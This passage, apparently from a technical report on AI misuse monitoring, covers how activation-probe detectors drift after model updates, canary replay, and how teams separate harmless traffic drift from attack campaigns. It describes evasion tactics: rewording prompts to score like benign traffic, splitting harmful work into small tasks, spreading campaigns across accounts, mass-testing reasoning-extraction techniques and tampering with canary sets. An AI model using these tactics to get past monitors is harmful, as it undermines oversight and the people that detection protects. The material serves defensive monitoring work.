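In the running example, a set of 1,000 benign canaries would produce no flags more than half the time, so it is too small to measure the flag rate. The team could build a much larger set from stored traffic. Reviewers would need to read only the prompts that score near the threshold, because the rest hardly affect the count. It would take less work to track a lower cut-off that about 1% of benign canaries normally exceed, or to estimate the rate from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, as explained later in this section.

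These sizes assume independent prompts. A set of 1,000 canaries made from 100 prompts with ten rewordings each gives much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports this problem with monitors for AI agents. One benchmark had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%, so the paper does not certify a 10% limit.

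A team can use fewer harmful canaries because a working detector catches a large share of them. If the true-positive rate is 74%, a team can estimate it with 200 canaries to within a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With only 20 canaries in a category, the standard deviation for that category is about ten points, so a team that wants results by category needs more.

The mix of benign prompts matters as well as their number. XSTest is a public set that includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" When Shire and Kim moved a frozen probe from the model Phi-3-mini to its successor Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by 17% on general benign prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts. A canary set without borderline prompts would have missed most of that change.

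### What happens to a frozen threshold when the model changes?

Shire and Kim's study is the most direct test of this question. They trained linear probes on a model's activations to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of stored benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a public successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The main results cover 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, so there are 18 combinations of update and dataset.

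The first nine cells mostly compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model made from it. The other nine compare successive versions of chat models or successive steps of their training. Each cell has thousands of benign and harmful test prompts that were not used to train the probe. Shire and Kim split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part to set the threshold and another to test it, and averaged the results. They count a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

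By this rule, the update damaged 11 of the 18 cells. The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cells and in two of the second nine, and it fell sharply in one cell. The table shows six of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.9170 to 0.9112 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 0.413 to 0.681 | 0.9199 to 0.9213 |
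| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 to 0.570 | 0.9163 to 0.9161 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 0.773 to 0.839 | 0.9814 to 0.9808 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 0.732 to 0.741 | 0.9777 to 0.9767 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.9776 to 0.9733 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is 17.4 rather than 15 because it is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. The ratio fell between 10 and 33 in 95% of the divisions, which illustrates how uncertain a threshold is when about ten prompts determine it.

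AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells. A team that checked only AUROC would have approved every update, including the one that cut detection from 0.738 to 0.365. That update lowered the scores, so the probe flagged far fewer prompts, both benign and harmful. If flag rates fell by the same ratios in the running example, daily flags would drop from 500 to about 54, which could look like an unusually quiet day.

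The second nine cells are closer to a live service, where a company would normally train the probe on a chat model and then replace that model with another. Three of them were damaged, compared with eight of the first nine. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the gap to the kind of update, because the input format also differed. The first nine used plain text, and most of the others used each model's chat template.

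Changes to the chat template may account for part of the increase in false positives. In both second-phase cells where the false-positive rate doubled, the text around the user's prompt changed along with the weights. For example, the Llama-3.1 chat model adds a default system message that Llama-3 did not have. The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. The update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 multiplied the false-positive rate by 2.3 for a probe that averages over the user's message, but halved it for a different probe that reads only the last position in the template.

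A looser threshold, with a 5% target, was somewhat less sensitive, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in five cells instead of ten. Very strict thresholds are probably more sensitive still. If benign scores follow a normal distribution and all rise by half a standard deviation, a 5% false-positive rate grows by a factor of 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.05% rate by 5.3. Shire and Kim did not test rates below 1%, where deployed misuse detectors such as Anthropic's operate.

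Even small updates can raise a detector's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. More training did not make the problem worse. They trained each version only once, so these numbers could vary, but the results are a good reason to replay canaries after every change to the weights.

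### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be their values before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ their values after it. The model assumes that the update shifts and stretches the whole distribution, so a prompt that used to score $s$ should now score

$$\tilde{s}=\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

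The share of these predicted scores at or above the old threshold is the predicted false-positive rate.

Suppose the benign logits are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is −0.5. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the false-positive rate is about 1%. An update then raises the mean to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.8. This puts the threshold only 1.67 standard deviations above the mean and raises the false-positive rate to 4.8%. If only the mean had changed, the rate would be 2.3%. The larger standard deviation has this much effect because the threshold is far out in the tail.

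Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second set of updates before they had any scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a version that allows a shift but no stretching. Many of those cases were easy because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that close 77.3% of the time and the shift-only version 40.9%.

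The shift-and-stretch model explains a change after the fact, because it uses scores from the updated model. It also explains why AUROC stays stable, since shifting and stretching benign and harmful scores in much the same way largely preserves their ranking.

### Which canary statistic should trigger an alarm?

The two-moment idea leads to a practical check that needs no new labels. The team runs its stored benign prompts through the updated model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and estimates the false-positive rate from a normal distribution. Where $T$ is the threshold and $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $x$, the estimated change is

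$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

In the worked example, $G$ is 4.9. The check gives an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on the first group of updates, this time with a probe at every second layer of each model. That gave 156 layer cells, about 103 of them damaged. They ran each check on stored prompts and used a separate set of benign prompts to determine whether each cell was damaged.

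| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test on benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule, based on criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, flags a cell if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It missed nearly all the damage. The KS test missed the least damage but raised alarms for almost half of the undamaged cells. Chance is very unlikely to explain those alarms, since the same prompts appear on both sides of the comparison. The score distribution had changed in those cells, but without doubling or halving the false-positive rate.

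With 1,000 stored prompts, counting flags directly worked about as well as estimating the flag rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With only 200, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cells better, because it uses every score instead of the two or so above the threshold. But the estimate assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and in eight of the nine headline cells from the first phase, the upper tail of the benign scores was heavier than a normal distribution's after the update. The estimate could be far off at a 0.05% threshold, so the direct count is the better choice there for a team with enough prompts.

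These figures would also be worse in a service where most updates are harmless, because about two-thirds of the layer cells were damaged. If only one update in ten caused damage, about half of the alarms from the estimated rate and about 19% of those from the KS test would be correct. The estimated rate would still be acceptable, because a company updates its model far less often than it receives traffic, and checking an alarm mostly means running more benign prompts through the new model.

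Once the team has confirmed the damage, it can set a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. In the first nine cells, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old true-positive rate. In one of the Mistral tests, that rate was 0.396 before the update and 0.351 after the reset.

Berlin extends the same idea to the whole range of scores. At each release, his method relabels the new model's scores so that 0.5 always means a 0.1% false-positive rate and 0.7 always means 0.01%. Staff can then keep the same thresholds after every update. He tested it with a single model on card-fraud data, not on probes. The false-positive rate on new data was within 2.3% of its target for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. The last result is partly luck, since it depends on 13 flagged transactions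 and its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.6 times the target.

### Why do other studies reach different conclusions about updates?

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* covers more kinds of update but judges them mainly by AUROC. Duan trained probes for four tasks on two chat models, froze them, and tested them in 2,520 combinations of task, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, and LoRA on top of a quantized model in 54%. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70, compared with none after quantization.

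Across all the updates, the share of probes with a drop of that size varied widely by task: 57% for private information, 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for prompts the model should refuse. The median probe for harmful prompts also lost ten percentage points of true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

Shire and Kim found much smaller AUROC changes, with a median fall of about 0.009 across their LoRA runs compared with 0.037 in Duan's. They don't explain the difference. It is possibly because Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's average over many tokens. When Shire and Kim tried probes that read the last position, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, but the same update slightly raised the AUROC of their averaging probe.

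Both studies support checking a probe after fine-tuning. Duan's results are weaker evidence that quantization is safe, because they do not include the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. A team that quantizes its model should still replay its benign canaries.

The same gap affects repairs. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a targeted test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising it above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair in 27 test cases, AUROC remained good, but the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other.

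Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. He applied probes trained on four base models to their chat versions and to reasoning models made by training the base on another model's written reasoning. The direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Even after a 35-degree rotation, a probe would keep cos 35°, or 82%, of its separation if nothing else changed.

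Tsatsos therefore considers the probes reusable, which is true of their ranking. But his study does not hold a threshold at a target false-positive rate, and in a second test set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Anyone who reuses such a probe still has to reset its threshold.

Given these results, changes in activations also seem to be a poor substitute for changes in scores. The direction can rotate a lot while AUROC hardly changes. When Shire and Kim compared the base versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate more than tripled even though a standard similarity measure for activations never fell below 0.993 out of 1.

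Activations can still reveal other problems with a model, such as harmful examples in its training data. *CANARY* (2026) looks for these by comparing the model's activations on the same unlabelled prompts before and after fine-tuning. It perfectly separated contaminated from clean training when 1% of the examples were harmful, before the model's outputs had visibly changed. However, this tests the model's training, not whether a probe's threshold still works.

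### Can a probe be less sensitive to updates?

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) give the probe angles between activations instead of the activations themselves. They run a fixed set of a few hundred prompts, called anchors, through the model and store the activations. For each new prompt, they join the activations from several layers into one long vector and measure the angle between it and each anchor's vector. If an update moved all activations in a coordinated way, many of the angles might stay about the same.

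Ordinary and anchored probes were trained on XSTest, and two Qwen2.5 models were then fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 4.8 to 9.8 points for the ordinary probes and by 0.1 to 4.2 points for the anchored probes. Quantization alone lowered it by at most 0.3 points for the anchored probes and by up to 3.6 points for the ordinary probes on the smaller model.

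Part of this advantage may come from reading six layers at once, since each ordinary probe read only one. Anchored probes that also read one layer did better than ordinary ones on the smaller model but usually worse on the larger one, where they lost up to 13 points. Updating the anchors' activations with the new model sometimes helped the single-layer probes, but it nearly doubled the main version's loss in some tests on the smaller model.

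The method can also transfer a probe to a completely different model, but the results for safety are less reliable. A probe trained to recognize unsafe replies in one dataset had an average AUROC of 86.4 on models similar to those used in its development, but only 57.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where 50 is chance. The tests after model updates report AUROC, not the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so anchored probes need canaries as much as ordinary ones do. The anchors cannot replace the canaries because they are part of the probe and have no labels for checking its errors.

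### Renewing and protecting the set

Canaries become outdated as customers and attackers change. A set built before a coding product launched may contain no long code files, even though these could now make up much of the traffic. The team should replace part of the set at a time and score the new prompts with the current model before the next update, so that each has an earlier score for the paired comparison. Keeping the previous model available lets the team add missing baselines later.

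Public prompts can also end up in training data. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on a public safety dataset, they found that 810 of the 6,400 training conversations contained prompts from their test data. Their conclusion held after they removed those prompts. A canary the model has seen in training may still produce different activations from an ordinary prompt, so private prompts are safer.

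Harmful canaries especially need to stay secret, because an attacker who knows them can avoid whatever they cover. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a related kind of canary, a secret factual question placed inside a user's session. Although each session had its own question, a simple attacker picked out 38% to 60% of the questions because they were short and factual. Replayed prompts that resemble ordinary requests should be harder to recognize.

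The stored set also needs protection from tampering. In Shire and Kim's tests, corrupting 1% of the benign prompts used to reset a threshold left the detector flagging fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

### What canaries cannot detect

Benign canaries do not measure detection. If an update changes only the scores of harmful prompts, the true-positive rate can fall while the false-positive rate stays steady. Label-free checks can also miss a malicious update. In Shire and Kim's tests, labelled harmful canaries caught every such case, although the researchers designed that check after seeing the attack results. Harmful canaries can reveal a loss of detection only in the categories they include, and a small set measures the loss only roughly. In five of nine cases, the fall in detection on the canaries was within a factor of 1.5 of the fall on the full test set.

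Even a large, well-chosen canary set contains only attacks the team already knows. If attackers started rewriting their requests as stories, a tactic that Google DeepMind's selected probe often missed, every canary score would stay the same because the system itself would not have changed.

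## Can the scores alone tell harmless traffic drift from an attack campaign?

Suppose the detector in the running example flags 650 exchanges instead of 500, a rise too large to be due to chance, while the canary scores stay the same. The traffic has probably changed, but the team doesn't know whether attackers are responsible. In general, the team can't determine this from the scores alone, however many it collects. It also has to assume that something about the traffic has stayed the same, and a new attack method can make that assumption false.

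### One live distribution, many explanations

The live distribution is still a mixture of benign and attack scores:

$$F_{\text{live}} = (1-\pi)F_{\text{benign}} + \pi F_{\text{attack}}$$

If both distributions on the right may change, the team can fit the data perfectly by setting π to zero and $F_{\text{benign}}$ equal to $F_{\text{live}}$, which describes a day without misuse. It can fit the data equally well with any other π by setting both distributions equal to $F_{\text{live}}$. Statisticians call π non-identifiable here because even unlimited data would not determine it.

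At least three things could explain the day with 650 flags. As before, a normal day has 100 harmful exchanges, and the detector flags 60 of them along with 440 benign ones.

| Explanation | Harmful exchanges | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More benign prompts that resemble attacks | 100 | 60 | 590 |
| More attacks, same methods | 350 | 210 | 440 |
| More attacks, new method caught 30% of the time | 600 | 210 | 440 |

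If the 150 extra flagged exchanges have the same scores in each case, and the attacks that escape detection score like ordinary traffic, then the three days have the same score distribution and no test on the scores could tell them apart.

### Which assumptions would settle the question?

The next table shows what the 650 flags reveal about the number of harmful exchanges under different assumptions, ignoring sampling noise.

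| Assumption | Harmful exchanges that day |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Benign scores have not changed | At least 210 |
| The team knows how attacks score | At most about 1,080 |
| Both | About 350 |

If benign scores have not changed, benign traffic accounts for 440 flags and the other 210 must be harmful. This is only a minimum, because other attacks may have scored like benign traffic. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, prove a general version of this limit. One of their examples comes from astronomy, where foreground stars with a known distribution contaminate a sample of stars from a distant galaxy. If α is the true share of the unknown component, $f_s$ its density and $f_b$ the density of the known component, the data reveal only

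$$\alpha_0=\alpha\left(1-\min\frac{f_s}{f_b}\right)$$

If 40% of 350 attacks have exactly the same score distribution as benign traffic, the ratio $f_s/f_b$ never falls below 0.4, so the team can recover at most 60% of the attacks, or 210. Patra and Sen's estimator compares whole distributions, as KS does, so it would also have trouble detecting a change confined to the highest scores.

If the team instead knows how attacks score but not how benign traffic scores, it can calculate only the maximum number of attacks. At a true-positive rate of 60%, 650 flags could come from at most about 1,080 attacks. The true number may be much lower, because benign prompts may account for many of the flags. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) describes a condition, called irreducibility, that would turn this maximum into an estimate. In this case, it requires that the benign score distribution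 not be a mixture that contains the attack score distribution. A group of benign security questions that score just like attacks would violate this condition.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, lists stronger conditions, one of which requires a region that contains only the known class. Suppose that no benign exchange ever scores above some extreme value, but 5% of a known attack's exchanges do. Ten scores above that value would then suggest about 200 attacks in total. The estimate fails if a new kind of benign prompt starts to score that high.

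Harmless drift and an attack can be easy to tell apart when both are known in advance, but a monitoring team rarely knows either. In a test on an image classifier, *USAD* (2026) uses a second collection of ordinary photographs as the harmless change and small, deliberate changes to pixels as the attack. At a 1% false alarm rate on harmless batches, its two statistics detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked batches.

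### Label-shift estimation

If both score distributions stay the same and only the amount of misuse changes, the team can solve the flag rate formula for π:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

If a detector flags 650 of a million exchanges, with a false-positive rate of 0.044% and a true-positive rate of 60%, the estimated number of harmful exchanges is 350. This estimate requires no labels for the live traffic, only error rates measured earlier on labelled data.

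Lipton, Wang and Smola develop this method for any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Their example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One week in January, it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the team can use the detector's known error rates to estimate how common the disease has become.

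The method assumes that each class looks the same as before, that every class in the live data also appears in the labelled data, and that the detector's outputs distinguish the classes. For a single threshold, the last assumption requires only that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

When misuse is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate has risen from 0.044% to 0.05%, the detector flags 60 more benign exchanges and the formula adds 100 false attacks to the estimate, as many as the real attacks on a normal day. Benign canaries would not reveal this error, because their mix of prompts stays fixed while the traffic changes. Chance variation in the flag count also gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 40 attacks.

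The team can partly check the assumption by also counting exchanges above a second cut-off, set well above the detector threshold. If 100 exchanges usually exceed it, 30 of them harmful, and attacks have risen from 100 to 350 with no change in method, about 175 should now exceed it (70 harmless and 105 harmful). A count of 115 would be 4.5 standard deviations too low, which would be strong evidence that the assumption is wrong. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general check, which reweights the labelled data by the estimated class shares and tests whether the result matches the live data. A match would not prove that misuse had risen, since benign prompts can score like attacks.

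### Why a new jailbreak breaks the estimate

A new jailbreak violates the first assumption, because harmful exchanges no longer score as they used to. In the third explanation above, there are 600 harmful exchanges, but the formula still gives 350. If the detector caught none of the new attacks, the estimate would stay at 100 however many there were.

Treating the jailbreak as a separate class does not fix the method, because the labelled data contain no examples of the jailbreak. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) compares this to the arrival of COVID-19 in a system trained only on older diseases. It shows that the share of a new class can still be identified if the known classes look the same as before and certain other conditions hold. For a probe, one sufficient condition is that one range of scores contains only benign exchanges and another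 contains only known attacks. A team cannot check that an attack it has never seen stays out of both ranges.

The problem is harder still if benign traffic changes at the same time. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove that Garg and colleagues' condition is then not enough. For any algorithm, some cases satisfy the condition and have a perfect classifier, yet the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%.

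They show that the new class becomes identifiable again under two other assumptions. The first is that some classifier can separate it perfectly from everything known. The second is that every kind of known input in the live data already occurs in the reference data, although its share may change. In misuse detection, a new coding product could violate the second by bringing in prompts unlike any in the reference data.

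The first assumption looks doubtful for probe scores. At the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose, their selected probe flagged 6.71% of benign security requests and missed 8.58% of short attacks, so the two groups' scores overlap. The full activations might separate the two groups better. Chaudhari and colleagues tested their method on photographs and product reviews, not on misuse.

### A harmless explanation for 150 extra flags

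A change in what customers use the service for can raise the flag rate even if each kind of request scores as before. Suppose 90% of exchanges in the running example are ordinary requests, which the detector flags at a rate of 0.02%, and the other 10% are security-related coding, which it flags at 0.32%. Together they produce the usual 500 flags. If the coding share rises to 15%, the overall rate rises from 0.05% to 0.065%, or 650 flags.

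To separate this effect from others, let $m_g$ be group $g$'s share of traffic and $r_g$ its flag rate, with primes for the new values. The change in the overall flag rate is then

$$\Delta=\sum_g (m'_g-m_g)\,r_g+\sum_g m'_g\,(r'_g-r_g)$$

The first sum is the change due to traffic mix, and the second is the change within groups. An attack campaign can produce the same total through the second sum. Suppose attackers send 250 requests disguised as security-related coding, and the detector flags 150 of them. The group's share of traffic hardly changes, but its flag rate rises from 0.32% to about 0.47%.

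| Day | Coding share | Ordinary flags | Coding flags | Due to mix | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 180 | 320 | – | – |
| More security-related coding | 15% | 170 | 480 | +150 | 0 |
| Attack campaign | 10% | 180 | 470 | 0 | +150 |

If both the mix and the rates change, the split depends on which change is calculated first. Suppose the coding share rises to 15% and the group's flag rate to 0.40%, for a total of 770 flags. With the formula above, 150 of the 270 extra flags come from the mix and 120 from changes within groups. Using the new rates in the first sum and the old shares in the second gives 190 from the mix and 80 from changes within groups. Averaging the two versions is a reasonable compromise.

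The gap between the groups in this example is realistic. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe with a moving average flagged 1.01% of ordinary coding prompts and 16.78% of benign security requests, a ratio of about 17, compared with 16 in the example. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% and 6.71%, respectively. At those rates, raising the share of security requests from 10% to 15% would increase the false-positive rate from 1.30% to 1.60%. The probes would probably flag everyday security work less often, because experts chose these security requests for their resemblance to attacks.

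The decomposition shows where the extra flags came from, but an attack can also change the traffic mix. Attackers could split a harmful project into 50,000 small coding requests that the detector flags at the usual 0.32%, which would look just like the harmless growth in the table. The flag rate within a group can also change without any new misuse. For example, after a widely reported hack, developers may ask whether their own code has the same flaw, which could raise the flag rate for security-related coding.

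The calculation also requires assigning exchanges to groups, which can't be done from the scores alone. The team may know which product each exchange came from without reading the text, but sorting exchanges by topic requires another classifier, whose errors can also change over time.

### Clues from timing, shape and spread

Analysts may still look for patterns that seem typical of attacks. Each has exceptions in both directions.

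| Supposed sign of an attack | Harmless event with the same sign | Attack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | A product launch brings in many users overnight | Attackers add a few requests a day for weeks |
| A bump at high scores, not a general shift | Hundreds of students get the same security exercise | Attackers find wording that scores like ordinary traffic |
| Change in one segment, not many | One large customer starts testing its own software for flaws | A jailbreak posted online spreads across products and countries |

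Computer security teams face similar exceptions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's infrastructure logs rather than misuse scores. The logs included harmless events that resemble attacks, such as launches, incident response and new software. Rules that judged each event alone found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day.

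An attack that starts slowly looks like ordinary growth and takes longer to detect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports simulations with a text classifier, in which unsafe prompts gradually entered a stream of safe ones. A KS monitor took an average of 94 prompts to detect a change phased in over 50 prompts, and 210 for one phased in over 200. In the second case, it detected nine of ten changes.

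The shape of the change is more informative when the team has a specific harmless explanation to test. If the coding share rose from 10% to 15%, about 50,000 exchanges a day moved from one group to the other. Unless the two groups have very similar scores, this would also change the distribution far below the detector threshold by enough for KS to detect, while a campaign of 250 exchanges would not. If only the flag count has changed, growth in coding is a poor explanation, but a few hundred students doing the same exercise is still a plausible one.

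Harmless groups can also produce a bump at high scores. The same study assembled text from five sources that it treated as benign, and the classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Some of those prompts may have been unsafe, but a popular new story-writing app could plausibly cause a similar bump. Even after the study removed all the high-scoring prompts, the mixed traffic raised the KS monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

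Attacks may not cause a noticeable shift in the scores. In another of the study's tests, which used 22 harmful prompts optimized to evade the classifier, the KS monitor on the classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Solozobov describes the same tactic in payment fraud, where criminals adapt their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones.

A campaign is harder to detect in any one segment when it is spread over many. If 150 extra flags all come from a segment that normally has 50, the rise is 21 standard deviations. If they are spread evenly over 100 segments that normally have five flags each, the rise in each is only 0.7 standard deviations. The change is still visible in the total, but it looks like a small, general drift.

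These clues can change the probability of a campaign but cannot settle the question. Suppose harmless events cause 20 alarms for every one caused by a campaign, and each clue is twice as common in campaigns as in harmless events. One clue would raise the probability of a campaign from about 5% to 9%, and three independent clues would raise it to about 29%. But the clues often occur together for harmless reasons, as when a launch suddenly brings many high-scoring prompts into one product, so the true probability would be lower. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the scores, such as from accounts, clusters of similar prompts and human labels, which the next section covers.

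### Drift in genuine recordings

Research on deepfake speech detectors shows how harmless inputs can cause alerts even when a monitor has examples of both classes. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) worked with audio embeddings, lists of numbers that a detector computes from a recording. They tested only offline and did not study misuse probes.

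Their monitor measures how far each recording's embedding lies from two references, one built from genuine training recordings and the other from fake ones. A recording counts as close to a reference if it lies within the distance that contains 95% of the reference's own recordings. If it is close to only one reference, the monitor treats it as familiar and the system accepts the detector's decision. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor sends it for review. Each alert therefore concerns one recording, as a misuse flag does, rather than a change in the whole distribution.

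Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors on three public datasets. For two detectors trained on the ASVspoof 5 benchmark, the monitor raised alerts on 78% and 81% of that benchmark's test recordings. Both genuine and fake recordings caused these alerts. The researchers suspect that the causes include differences in audio compression and recording conditions, and types of fake that were absent from the training data.

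The two references did not reliably show what caused the drift either. With a detector trained on the older ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, some of that benchmark's fake test recordings moved towards the genuine reference, and many genuine recordings from ASVspoof 5 moved into the region for fakes.

The monitor still prevented many errors. One detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59.43% of the fakes in the 2019 test set as genuine. The monitor cut the share that passed without an alert to 0.15% by sending 99.7% of all recordings in that set for review.

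## What further evidence reveals a new attack campaign?

The team can investigate whether attackers sent the 150 extra flagged exchanges in the running example by examining the accounts behind the flags, the wording of the prompts and what senders do after a refusal, and by using a second classifier and human reviewers. It needs to distinguish between the three explanations from the previous section: more benign prompts that resemble attacks, more attacks with known methods, and more attacks with a new method. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from case reports and offline tests.

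### Which accounts sent the flagged exchanges?

Suppose a detector usually flags 500 exchanges from 450 accounts, and now flags 650. If benign prompts that resemble attacks have become more common among all customers, the number of flagged accounts should also rise by about 30%, to 585. If six new attackers sent all 150 extra exchanges, it would rise only to 456.

The team must also account for how much traffic each account sends. If 100,000 accounts each send ten exchanges per day and the detector flags 0.05% of them at random, an account with three flags in one day should appear about once every two years. But an account that sends 1,000 security-related coding requests per day, at the 0.32% flag rate used earlier, would get three or more flags on 62% of days.

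A large campaign can spread its traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected Claude's outputs to train their own models. They generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. To detect such a campaign, the team has to link accounts by shared features such as network addresses, payment details and creation dates.

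Account age can also help reveal a campaign. If accounts less than a week old usually produce 25 flags a day and suddenly produce 175, the rise is 30 standard deviations. A product launch can raise this count too by bringing in new accounts, so the team should check whether the flag rate among new accounts has risen, as with any other segment of traffic.

An account doesn't always correspond to one person, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen access keys. His software rotated among the keys so that his requests blended in with their owners' requests. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those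 customers spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In both cases, the account's totals would mix the concerning requests with other people's.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Automated campaigns often reuse a template. Anthropic reports that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. His program always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Alibaba, which ran the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, added the same instruction to each request. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

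Software can find similarly worded prompts by comparing short word sequences. If two prompts each contain 40 different five-word sequences and share 30, they contain 50 different sequences in total, so the overlap is 30/50, or 60%. The team should first remove any text that a business customer's product adds to every request, or all of that customer's traffic will look like one cluster. Attackers can defeat this comparison by rewording each prompt, but comparing activations or other numerical summaries of meaning may still group the reworded versions.

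A template can also link new accounts to old ones. Anthropic expected the person in Bangladesh to return after it banned his accounts, so it built detectors for the operation's behaviour. TechInformed reports that the company has built "behavioral fingerprinting" classifiers to detect coordinated distillation.

Repetition shows that exchanges have a common origin, but not that they are harmful. Students who paste in the same security exercise also produce a cluster. One person in Kenya used Claude to write political posts, in batches of exactly 50, that looked like spontaneous public opinion. He used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. A reviewer therefore has to read a few examples from each cluster, which takes much less time than reading every exchange.

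### What senders do after a refusal

Attackers often try again when the model refuses or the detector blocks them. An Iranian actor building phishing pages and spyware used free accounts across 16 organizations that he had registered. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In another case, an AI company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning, then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. A team that looks for such tests may get a warning before the main campaign begins.

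One sign of a new campaign is a series of similar prompts from one account, with scores that fall from above the detector threshold to just below it. Harmless users produce this pattern too, because someone whose ordinary question was blocked will often rephrase it. Suppose 12% of flagged users are attackers, and half of them rephrase at least three times, compared with 10% of harmless flagged users. Then about 41% of the users who rephrase that often are attackers. They are a good group to review first, but most of them would still be harmless.

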